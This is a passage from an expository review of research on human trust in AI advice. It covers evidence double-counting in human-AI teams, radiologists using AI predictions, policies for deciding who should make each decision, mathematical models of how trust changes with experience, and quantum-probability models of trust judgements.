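If the AI's capability is below the lower threshold, the worker does best alone, a case Kong and colleagues call impairment. Between the thresholds the team does best (complementarity), and above the upper threshold the AI does best alone (automation). The lower threshold is positive only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2, so at full trust (β = 1) an AI can do harm only if the worker already has more than half of the AI's cues.

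As overlap grows, the thresholds move closer together. At an overlap of 0.5, a worker with a capability of 1 who trusts the AI fully benefits from any AI that is less than 81.6% accurate on its own. At an overlap of 0.9, she benefits only if the AI is between 73.6% and 76.8% accurate, because a less accurate AI misleads her and a more accurate one would do better without her.

This worker, who is right 76.0% of the time alone, now has an AI with a capability of 0.5, which is right 69.1% of the time. The last column shows what an ideal Bayesian would achieve with the same two sources.

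| Overlap | Trust | Team accuracy | Ideal accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 0 | 0.285 | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.285 | 76.1% | 76.1% |

When the evidence doesn't overlap, she double-counts nothing, and cutting trust to 0.285 leaves her two points worse off. With an overlap of 0.9, full trust leaves her worse off than never seeing the AI's output, and the same cut removes nearly all of the harm. She still treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own, but gives it so little weight that the mistake hardly matters.

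The accuracy formula also shows how much trust would be best. A yes-or-no decision depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so a worker who neglects overlap completely decides exactly like an ideal Bayesian if her trust is

β = τ_H (1 − λ) / (τ_H − τ_A λ)

This is 0.18 in the last two rows, 1 if the AI is as capable as she is, and above 1 if the AI is more capable. Low trust therefore protects people only from AIs weaker than they are, and adds to their losses when the AI is stronger.

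Kong and colleagues split the total shortfall from the ideal into a loss from neglecting the overlap and a loss from trusting too little. They relate these to the discrimination loss and reliance loss of Guo and colleagues. In the bottom row of the table, neglecting the overlap lowers accuracy by 0.8 points and low trust raises it by about 0.8, so a manager who corrected only the low trust would make the worker less accurate.

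A more capable AI can also lower the team's accuracy. At an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1% as the AI's capability rises from 0 to about 0.29, because each additional cue adds more evidence to double-count. It then rises, returning to 76.0% at a capability of 0.8. At full trust, double-counting never makes this worker more than about 1.3 percentage points less accurate than working alone, so it can't explain large failures of human-AI teams unless people also trust the AI too much.

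Kong and colleagues recommend that designers withhold the AI's output in the impairment region, show it in the complementarity region and automate beyond that. They also suggest training AIs to supply what people lack, since at a fixed capability less overlap always helps a worker who double-counts. Making the AI bigger may not reduce overlap, because if it improves by picking up more cues at random from a fixed pool, its expected overlap with a given worker stays equal to the share of the pool she already knows.

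### ChatBench

Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, chosen at random. They analyzed 2,199 cases, from 315 workers and 389 questions, in which the worker answered alone before the AI recommended a definite answer.

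Help from the AI raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, but GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, which puts GPT-4o in the automation region. Workers with Llama were right 79.5% of the time, against 78.7% for Llama alone. That difference is well within what chance could produce, so Llama is on the border between complementarity and automation. Workers responded to the two AIs in much the same way, and about 93% of the difference in accuracy gains between the two groups came from the difference in the AIs' capability.

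The estimate of trust is 0.285, so workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal Bayesian would. They still switched to GPT-4o's answer in 70% of their disagreements with it. A small weight can have this effect when the AI's evidence is strong. The researchers measured this evidence by the AI's share of correct answers in ChatBench's records, which cover up to 50 runs of each AI on each question. In 62% of cases the AI was always right or always wrong, and the researchers capped the log-odds for these at 5.3 in either direction. Workers who called themselves very confident were right 79% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.3, or about a quarter of 5.3.

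The workers, however, read only one reply and never saw the 50 runs. Even a perfect Bayesian could not have known from that reply that the AI would give the same answer every time. The low estimate is therefore partly due to missing information, so calling it "undertrust" is harsh.

To see what better-calibrated trust would achieve, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settles disagreements between the worker and the AI by picking the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule follows the AI in 92% of disagreements and raises accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, slightly less than always accepting GPT-4o's answer. With Llama, the rule lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. Real workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, which the rule could not do.

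The data provide much less evidence about double-counting. A direct estimate puts the overlap at only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with the most overlap in mathematics (0.20) and none in moral reasoning. At a trust of 0.285, impairment requires an overlap above 0.86, so ChatBench can't show whether impairment occurs. Inferring overlap from the workers' behaviour instead gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, reversing their order. The 0.48 can't be right, because together with the estimated capabilities it implies a correlation above 1 between the workers' evidence and GPT-4o's. Estimates of awareness range from 0.3 to 1 depending on the method. Kong and colleagues reject complete neglect but accept that the data identify awareness only weakly.

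Both AIs date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. The theory predicts automation for stronger models. If people double-count and there is any overlap, the upper threshold is finite, and an AI that keeps improving will eventually pass it. Low trust lowers this threshold. With trust at 0.285 and no overlap, the AI does better alone once its capability is 2.3 times the worker's. Llama's estimated capability was already about four times the workers', so by this formula it should have beaten its teams, but it did not. The formula is for yes-or-no questions and leaves out what people learn from reading an explanation, so it may predict automation at too low a capability.

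### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Stronger evidence of double-counting comes from professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an AI trained on about 224,000 X-rays, or both. For each finding, they reported a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

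Most of the radiologists, 159, read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would not remember the AI's figure. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings allowed comparison of the same radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the AI.

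The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It had an 85% chance of ranking a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, and an ideal combination of human and AI would have had an 88% chance. Radiologists took the AI into account, moving their probabilities 18% closer to its own, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not receive, reduced their error by 4%.

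The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation from earlier research on how people update beliefs:

reported log-odds = b × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

An ideal Bayesian has b = d = 1 and computes the likelihood ratio given what she already knows. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also ignored the overlap between its evidence and their own, using the likelihood ratio that would be right for an independent source.

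Underweighting alone could not have produced the losses. Someone who only gives the AI too little weight still moves her estimate in the right direction, just not far enough, so whenever the AI changes her decision, the change is an improvement. Ignoring overlap can move her estimate in the wrong direction, as it did for the radiologist who went from 88% to 92% when she should have gone down to 80%. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas an ideal Bayesian would have lowered them. According to the model, ignoring the overlap pushed the update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

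This is good evidence that radiologists double-count, with two reservations. First, the calculation assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reports without the AI capture everything her evidence has in common with the AI's. If they don't, the estimate of the ideal update is off. Second, the study measures accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The results hold up under several other versions of this standard, but all of them rest on radiologists' opinions. If the AI detected something that radiologists as a group tend to miss, the study would count it as an error.

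Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The answer depends on how the cost of a missed diagnosis compares with the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10. For airspace opacity, one of the two main findings studied, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If they used the prediction as ideal Bayesians would, they should always see it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless training can correct how radiologists use the prediction, which the experiment did not test.

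### Choosing who decides without a model of the mind

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that a designer can make this choice using only one curve, V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. The paper calls V a sufficient statistic because, under its assumptions, nothing else about human behaviour affects which policy is best, so the designer doesn't need to estimate anyone's overlap, awareness or trust.

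An AI that gives a statement a 95% chance of being true is right 95% of the time if it classifies the statement itself. If people who see the 95% are right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide. In general, the AI should decide whenever

V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}

This never happens for an ideal Bayesian, since she could always follow the AI. A V below this line shows that people respond too little to the AI, whatever the reason. If V is convex (curved upwards), giving people the exact probability is at least as good as giving them a vaguer message. V might not be convex if confident predictions made people stop thinking for themselves.

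The researchers tested this by having online participants judge whether statements were true, with probabilities from GPT-4o. They estimated V from one group, used it to predict how five policies would perform, and then tested the policies on new participants. Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and otherwise let people decide after seeing its probability, but letting them decide without the probability worked about as well. As in radiology, dividing the cases between people and the AI brought almost all the benefit. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability clearly helped, and a three-level signal did about as well as the exact figure. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was too weak to make a vaguer message worthwhile.

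The method assumes that only the probability x matters, not how the AI arrived at it. This assumption fails when the person's evidence overlaps strongly with the AI's. Suppose the two have identical evidence, and a message reveals only that the AI's probability averages 50%. If the AI's probability is 50% in every such case, the person's probability is also 50%, and they can only guess. If it is 0% in half of the cases and 100% in the other half, the person knows the answer every time. In the fact-checking data, the correlation between human and AI assessments was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so the method passed its test where the assumption was nearly correct. Two radiologists, or a radiologist and an AI, reading the same X-ray may be a much harder case.

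The curve can also be used to project results for better AIs, provided people respond to a given probability as they did before. Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy then sends a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and it is barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This fits Kong and colleagues' theoretical prediction of automation, although the two methods share almost no assumptions.

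### Weights and the reasons behind them

The two experiments found different reasons why people respond too little to AI. In radiology, participants gave their own evidence nearly the right weight and the AI far too little. In fact-checking, they gave the AI about the right weight and their own evidence too much. So the first group needs to trust the AI more, while the second needs to trust their own evidence less. Yes-or-no decisions can't distinguish these two errors, because a person who weights her own evidence at 1 and the AI's at 0.25 makes exactly the same decisions as one who uses 4 and 1. Only reported probabilities can distinguish them, and only if people report what they believe.

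A low weight is also weak evidence that a person has a low opinion of the AI. Of the radiologists who gave the AI a weight of 0.26, only 16% thought it inaccurate and only 13% thought it unlikely to be helpful in practice. Most seem to have trusted it in the ordinary sense but not known how to use it. Averages also hide differences between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI.

The results also may not extend beyond the questions in the experiment. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) re-examines Bansal and colleagues' finding of complementarity, which covered two tasks on the sentiment of reviews and one on the law school admission test. If one treats the questions as a sample of those the researchers could have asked, the finding holds for the reviews but not for the law school test. The ChatBench analysis accounted for chance in the selection of workers but not in the selection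 of the 389 questions, so its border between complementarity and automation may be less certain than it looks.

All these estimates also treat a person's weights as fixed. But in the fact-checking experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each of 30 or 40 statements, so they could have changed their opinion of the AI or of themselves.

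## How trust changes with experience

A person's trust in a system changes as they work with it and see it succeed or fail. Since the early 1990s, researchers have modeled this change with equations in which trust after a task depends on trust before it and on how the task went. The equations differ in how much one failure changes trust, and in whether a failure matters less after a hundred successes.

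### From ratings to hidden trust

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe an early experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and rate their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to their data:

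trust = 0.57 × last trust − 0.74 × fault + 0.30 × last fault + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × last performance

In the equation, performance is a percentage and fault size ranges from 1 (an average error of 15%) to 4 (35%). The largest fault immediately lowers trust by about 3 points, but if performance holds up, only half a point of that loss remains one trial later. If the fault persists, the loss grows to about 4 points. Adding earlier trials to the equation did not improve the fit. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) added operators' confidence in their own manual control to predict what they did. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias together explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers.

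Lee and Moray's equation relies on repeated trust ratings. Xu and Dudek's *OPTIMo* (2015) treats trust as a latent variable and infers it mainly from behaviour, specifically when a human supervisor takes over from a robot. In the model, trust changes with the robot's latest performance and with any change in that performance. The probability of a takeover depends on trust, on how trust has just changed and on whether the task has changed. The model uses Bayes' rule to estimate trust from the supervisor's behaviour, lowering the estimate after a takeover and raising it after a period without one. Occasional ratings make the estimate more precise. A robot could use the estimate to choose its actions, but the inferred reason for a takeover may be wrong. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the model has no variable for risk, so it cannot distinguish a supervisor who takes over because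 a crash would be expensive from one who thinks the robot performs badly.

### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, give each person two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. A success adds w_s to α and a failure adds w_f to β. Predicted trust is the good share of the total:

trust = α / (α + β)

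The full model treats each trust rating as a random draw from a Beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, has this share as its mean, and narrows as the totals grow. If the two weights are equal, the formula is the standard Bayesian estimate of an unknown success rate. Unequal weights let a failure count for more or less than a success.

Suppose a person starts with α = 60 and β = 40, so their trust is 0.60, and each success adds 20 to α while each failure adds 50 to β. A success on the first task raises trust to 80/120 = 0.67, while a failure lowers it to 60/150 = 0.40. After 90 successes and 10 failures, α is 1,860, β is 540, and trust is 0.775. One more failure then lowers trust by less than 0.02.

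Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three regularities from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous value, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as people gain experience with the same system. Lee and Moray's linear equation has the first property but not the third, since a fault of a given size lowers trust by the same number of points on trial 60 as on trial 1. The equation can also produce values outside the scale. With no faults and performance steady at 90%, trust settles just above the maximum of 10.

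The second regularity, that trust drops sharply after failures and rises slowly after successes, doesn't by itself show that people weigh failures more. Even if someone weighs both equally, when their trust is 0.9 it falls nine times as far after a failure as it rises after a success. Without this difference, a system that succeeds nine times out of ten would keep pushing their trust up indefinitely. Researchers therefore have to estimate the weights by fitting a model.

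Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an existing experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang estimated typical parameters from the other 38, then gave the model that person's first 10 ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The model predicted the remaining ratings with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

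The comparison is hardly fair to OPTIMo, because Guo and Yang removed the data on human interventions, which OPTIMo was built to use, in order to compare the three models on equal terms. They also did not test the simplest alternative, which repeats the person's last known rating and could do well because ratings barely move after the first few dozen trials. Predictions were more accurate when people reported their trust more often, with an error of 0.059 for a rating every second trial and 0.085 for one every 25 trials.

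Guo and Yang then grouped participants by their average trust and by how badly the model predicted it, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" change their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" swing up and down, and "disbelievers" report very low trust throughout. Because prediction error was one of the grouping criteria, "oscillator" is partly a label for people the model fits badly. Still, Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types in a similar task with 130 people and a less reliable detector (62% to 70%). They counted 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators.

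Disbelievers followed the detector without looking at the images on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian group. The extra checking did not make them significantly better at finding threats, and it lowered their scores on the steering task. Chung and Yang could predict a person's type from a personality and attitude survey with 70% accuracy, but guessing "Bayesian" for everyone would do about as well, since 70% of all participants belonged to that group.

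### Is it a mistake to weigh failures more?

If a system's reliability r never changes, the starting totals eventually stop mattering and trust settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

Guo and Yang illustrate their model with the weights of 20 and 50 used above. For a system that is right 90% of the time, trust then settles at 18/(18 + 5) = 0.78, and further experience does not raise it to 0.9. Expressed as odds, settled trust equals the true odds of success multiplied by w_s/w_f, here 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, so this person underrates every system's odds of success by the same factor. Trust settles at 0.48 for a system that is right 70% of the time and at 0.975 for one that is right 99% of the time. The person can still tell which system is better, but only someone with equal weights ends up calibrated.

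Whether that matters depends on how the person uses the number. Suppose they treat it as a probability, and a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 5 and deciding alone earns nothing. The system succeeds with probability 0.9, so using it earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points on average and is worthwhile. With a trust of 0.78, the same calculation gives about −0.3. The person therefore refuses the system, having counted the loss from failure twice, first in their trust and then in the decision.

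Suppose a person relies on the system whenever their trust is above one half. Settled trust is above one half exactly when r × w_s is greater than (1 − r) × w_f. If each success gains 20 points and each failure loses 50, this is also the condition under which relying on the system gains points on average. The unequal weights therefore lead to the right decision for someone facing those stakes. The gap between settled trust of 0.78 and reliability of 0.9 is an error if trust is meant to estimate reliability, but it may be sensible if trust already accounts for the losses from failures.

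Participants in the drone experiment rated the drones' reliability as well as their own trust, so the data could distinguish between these interpretations. If people estimated reliability correctly but reported lower trust, they were probably taking the consequences of failures into account. But Guo and Yang fitted the model only to the trust ratings.

It is also unclear how many people weigh failures more than successes. Most of Guo and Yang's participants did. In Chung and Yang's larger sample, the Bayesian group weighed successes slightly more, with an average weight of 2.21 for successes and 1.88 for failures. The disbelievers' averages were 0.43 and 6.48. With these averages and a reliability of 66%, trust would settle at about 0.70 for the Bayesian group and 0.11 for the disbelievers. It may therefore be only a minority of people who weigh failures much more than successes.

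These limits lie far outside the experiment, however. The Bayesian group started with totals that added up to 360, and 100 trials added only about 210 more, so their first impressions still outweighed everything they had seen. In the model, larger totals make trust change more slowly and also make predicted ratings scatter less. Erratic ratings alone therefore lead to small fitted totals, and the weights are on the same scale. The oscillators, for example, started with totals of about 7.

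### Relearning what the AI's confidence means

The Beta model has one level of trust for the whole system. Many AI systems also report how sure they are of each answer, and then a user has to learn what "80% sure" is worth. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe the user's current belief as a straight line in log-odds. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then

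log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The intercept b is baseline trust. A person with a high b thinks the AI is better than it claims to be. The slope w is sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence, and at w = 0 the person ignores it. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts the stated confidence exactly. The person in the Beta example, who cuts the odds of success by the same factor for every system, would have w = 1 and b = log(0.4), or −0.92.

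After each answer the person finds out whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0), and the prediction error is δ = g − v. Both parts of the line then move in proportion to it:

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × δ

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to explain conditioning in animals, a surprising result changes beliefs more than an expected one. Li and Steyvers allow separate learning rates for right and wrong answers.

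The average participant began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so an AI that reported 80% confidence seemed 83% likely to be right. If that AI is wrong, b drops to 0.22 and w to 0.63, using the learning rates fitted to people who had an overconfident AI (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w after a wrong answer). The next time the AI reports 80%, the person thinks it has a 75% chance of being right.

In the experiment, 200 people watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. They learned the outcome after each of 50 trials. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in all four conditions.

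| AI's confidence | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 | Baseline trust b, first to last trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 0.61 to 0.27 |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 0.62 to −1.9 |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 0.57 to 2.5 |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 0.60 to 0.45 |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well, and their baseline trust moved in the right direction. In the reversed condition, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn (their accuracy over the last 20 trials did not exceed 60%), compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Those who learned the reversal ended with an average slope of −2.15. The others ended at 0.01, so they had apparently learned that high confidence did not mean the AI was right, but not that it meant the AI was probably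 wrong.

Li and Steyvers attribute the difference between learners and non-learners to learning rates. After a wrong answer, learners changed their sensitivity to confidence about 30 times as fast as non-learners. But the researchers estimated these rates from the same answers they used to decide who had learned, so the rates describe the non-learners' failure to learn more than they explain it.

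The fitted rates also suggest that people do not always give failures more weight than successes. Wrong answers moved baseline trust more than right ones when the AI was overconfident (0.46 against 0.29), but less when it was underconfident (0.14 against 0.51). People seem to have learned more from whichever outcome was more informative about that AI.

The quick learning is less reassuring because the task was much easier than real work. The AI's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers that an ideal observer could have told them apart 97% of the time. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply an ideal slope of 8, so even the "standard" AI was far from calibrated. When it reported 70%, it was almost always right. The fitted slopes in the first three conditions rose to between 2.7 and 2.9, which means people had roughly found the cut-off between right and wrong answers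 but treated it as much less sharp than it was. Fifty trials would teach people less about a real system whose right and wrong answers often come with similar confidence. Participants also had no useful evidence of their own, so unlike a radiologist, they never had to choose between the AI's judgement and theirs.

### Losing trust and getting it back

A short run of confident mistakes can do lasting damage to users' trust in an AI system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence figure. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They then learned the result and won or lost the amount they had bet.

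The control group saw a system whose confidence was a good guide to whether it was right throughout. Another group saw the same system except on questions 11 to 15, where it was wrong with a confidence of at least 70%. After those errors, this group bet about 5 cents on average and earned 4.0 cents per question, while the control group bet about 7 cents and earned 5.2. A third group saw five answers that were right but came with low confidence. This group lost less trust, but its earnings dropped nearly as much, to 4.2 cents per question.

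The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. One error had no statistically clear effect on bets. Total earnings from question 19 onwards were 207 cents with no errors, 188 with one, 158 with five and 118 with nine. When the errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other type, even though the system had made no confident errors there.

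Bets barely recovered. Participants who had seen five errors bet an average of 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it, while the control group's average went from 6.6 to 6.8 cents. Judgement did recover. The same participants were right about the system 86% of the time in the earlier period and 90% in the later one, but they did not raise their bets. Their caution cost them money, because anyone who is right more than half the time earns the most on average by betting the full 10 cents.

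The gap in bets did not shrink at all, but the equations predict that trust recovers. In Lee and Moray's equation, 57% of a disturbance carries over from one trial to the next, so the effect of a few errors should be gone within ten trials. The effect lasts longer in the Beta model. With equal weights and starting totals of 1 and 1, that model predicts that five errors put trust 21 percentage points below the control group's, and that the gap shrinks to 6 points by question 60.

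The bets are an imperfect test of these models. Dhuliawala and colleagues use them as a measure of trust, but a participant who was sure that an answer was wrong could also bet 10 cents. The bets therefore measure people's confidence in their own judgment of the system. Five losses in a row might lower that confidence even in someone whose opinion of the AI has recovered.

The researchers then trained statistical models to predict each bet. A model that used only the AI's current confidence was off by 2.9 cents on average, and one that also used the history of the interaction was off by 2.0 cents. A recurrent neural network, which can keep track of the order of events, was off by 1.8 cents. The most useful item in the history was the person's own average bet so far, so much of the improvement from adding history may reflect differences between people who bet high and people who bet low, rather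 than changes in anyone's trust.

### Trust as a hidden state

In the models described so far, trust varies along a continuous scale. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead use a hidden Markov model, in which trust switches between a few hidden states. One equation gives the probability of each starting state, based on the person's background and the first task. A second gives the probability of moving from one state to another, based on the current task and what happened in the last one. A third gives the probability of accepting the AI's advice in each state. The researchers label the states low, medium and high trust only after fitting the model to people's choices, according to how often people in each state accept advice.

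The data came from 245 online workers, who each judged in 20 cases whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right in 15 of the 20. Workers gained 10 points for a right answer and lost points for a wrong one, 5 in one group and 20 in the other. A model with three trust states fitted the data best. It predicted individual choices better than a cost-benefit calculation, an explicit equation for trust and three general machine-learning methods. Its accuracy dropped when the researchers removed the last outcome from the equation for how trust changes, and also when they removed it from the equation for reliance. Outcomes therefore seem to affect reliance directly as well as through trust.

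Only some of the fitted transitions look like changes in trust. People in the high state who had accepted advice were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice was right than if it was wrong. But people in the low state who had accepted advice were 23 points more likely to move to the medium state if the advice was wrong than if it was right, and there is no obvious reason why a bad experience would raise trust. The hidden states may be patterns of behaviour that only sometimes resemble trust. Participants also saw the AI's advice along with the task, so "accepting" it includes cases where they would have given the same answer anyway.

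Higher stakes made people less likely to change state in either direction. This doesn't show whether people build the severity of failure into their trust, because the penalty for a wrong answer was the same whether they followed the AI or overruled it. With equal penalties, the best choice is the answer more likely to be right, however large the penalty. A proper test would set a larger penalty for following bad advice than for rejecting good advice, and measure whether the weight on failures grows.

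### Where the models disagree

| Model | What it predicts | How much a failure matters after long experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and Moray | Trust ratings | As much as at the start |
| OPTIMo | Trust, inferred from takeovers and some ratings | As much as at the start |
| Guo and Yang | Trust ratings | Less and less |
| Li and Steyvers | Judgements that the AI is right or wrong | More if it is surprising |
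| Li and colleagues | Acceptance of advice | Depends on the current state |

The models' scores can't establish which is best, because the models predict different things. An error of 0.072 on a rating can't be directly compared with the 75% of people's judgements that Li and Steyvers's model matches. A model that predicts ratings well may also predict reliance poorly, since reliance also depends on workload and self-confidence. Acceptance and takeovers are more useful targets for a designer who wants to know when people will stop checking, while judgements about the AI are better for a researcher who wants to know whether people have understood the system.

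All five models cover only trust in a system's competence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that trust may also concern morality, fairness or transparency, and no entry in the table would change if users found out that the system had treated some group unfairly. The models that use ratings also assume that asking people about their trust doesn't alter it, which quantum-probability models do not assume.

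Models disagree most sharply over how quickly old experience should fade. The Beta model never discounts old experience, which is ideal if reliability is constant but means that more experienced users are slower to notice when a system gets worse. Suppose a person who weights successes and failures equally has seen 90 successes in 100 tasks, and an update then lowers the system's reliability from 90% to 60%. After another 100 tasks, their trust is still 0.75. If they had seen 1,000 tasks before the update, with the same success rate, it would be 0.87.

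With a constant learning rate, trust adapts equally fast however long the person has used the system. If it moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, it covers half the distance to the new reliability in about seven tasks. But it never settles, and with a steady reliability of 90% it would keep fluctuating by about 7 percentage points around the right value. Someone who expects the system to change should accept some of this fluctuation, so a few of Guo and Yang's oscillators may have been reasonable people who doubted that the drones would stay the same.

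### Systems that change

Guo and Yang list constant reliability as a limitation and call for tests with machines that learn and improve. The Beta model could give less weight to older outcomes if its success and failure totals were both multiplied by, for example, 0.95 before each new outcome was added. All earlier tasks together would then never count for more than about 20 new ones. But the right discount depends on how often the system changes, and experiments with fixed reliability can't show whether people adjust to the frequency of those changes.

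The experiments are also short. Participants in the drone studies completed 100 trials in one sitting, while participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment took about nine minutes and those in the betting game took under seven. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish between trust that shifts within seconds or minutes, trust that people learn over hours or days, and general attitudes that form over years. Apart from Lee and Moray's three-day study, the evidence here covers the shifts within seconds or minutes and perhaps the beginning of learned trust.

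Some of these findings probably apply to AI systems that developers update often. People can learn to correct for a consistent bias in an AI's confidence, so they could presumably learn to correct for a new bias after an update, provided they find out whether the answers were right. The betting game comes closest to a real update, since the system's behaviour changed at question 11 and changed back at question 16. The five bad answers still affected bets 45 questions later, and also affected bets on topics where the system had made no mistakes. After developers fix a fault, users may therefore continue to distrust the system, including the parts that always worked.

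An announcement might help, because a user who knows the system is new has a reason to discount its past. None of the five models includes such information. In the Beta model, one could represent it by shrinking both totals in the same proportion at each update, which leaves trust unchanged but lets the next few outcomes change it more.

Trust may also recover more slowly outside the laboratory. In the betting game, participants saw whether every answer was right, even when they had bet nothing on it. An office worker who gives up on an AI assistant after a bad week no longer sees its answers, so their trust may stay low even if the next version is much better.

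## Quantum-probability models of trust judgements

Some researchers model trust with the mathematics of quantum theory, without making any claim about quantum physics in the brain. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) explains that such models describe judgement at a high level, and that a classical system such as a neural network may produce the judgements.

Quantum theory is attractive for modelling trust because its mathematics allows a measurement to change the thing measured. Lee and Moray's equation and the Beta model both treat a trust rating as a reading of a level the person already had. In a quantum-probability model, a person may have no definite level of trust until someone asks. Before that, they lean towards several answers at once. Answering settles them on one, and their later judgements start from there. If this is right, people who are asked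 about an AI halfway through a task may trust it more or less at the end than people who saw the same things but weren't asked.

### Total probability and interference

Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, looked for this effect in 192 people, mostly online workers, with some graduate students from a school for military officers. Participants acted as image analysts and saw 21 pictures that a simulated AI had labelled. One group had to agree or disagree with the labels, while the other only acknowledged them. Everyone then had between 5 and 35 seconds to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI. Humr and Canan count a rating of 75 or more as delegation and use delegation as their measure of trust, although it is closer to an intention to rely.

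The law of total probability gives the delegation rate in the first group:

P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate | agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate | disagree)

With 5 seconds for the rating, 71.0% of answers agreed with the AI and 29.0% disagreed. People delegated after 59.7% of the agreements and 13.9% of the disagreements, so the overall delegation rate was (0.710 × 0.597) + (0.290 × 0.139) = 0.464, or 46.4%. If people in the other group silently agreed or disagreed in the same proportions, and then delegated at the same rates, they should also have delegated 46.4% of the time, but they delegated 41.2% of the time.

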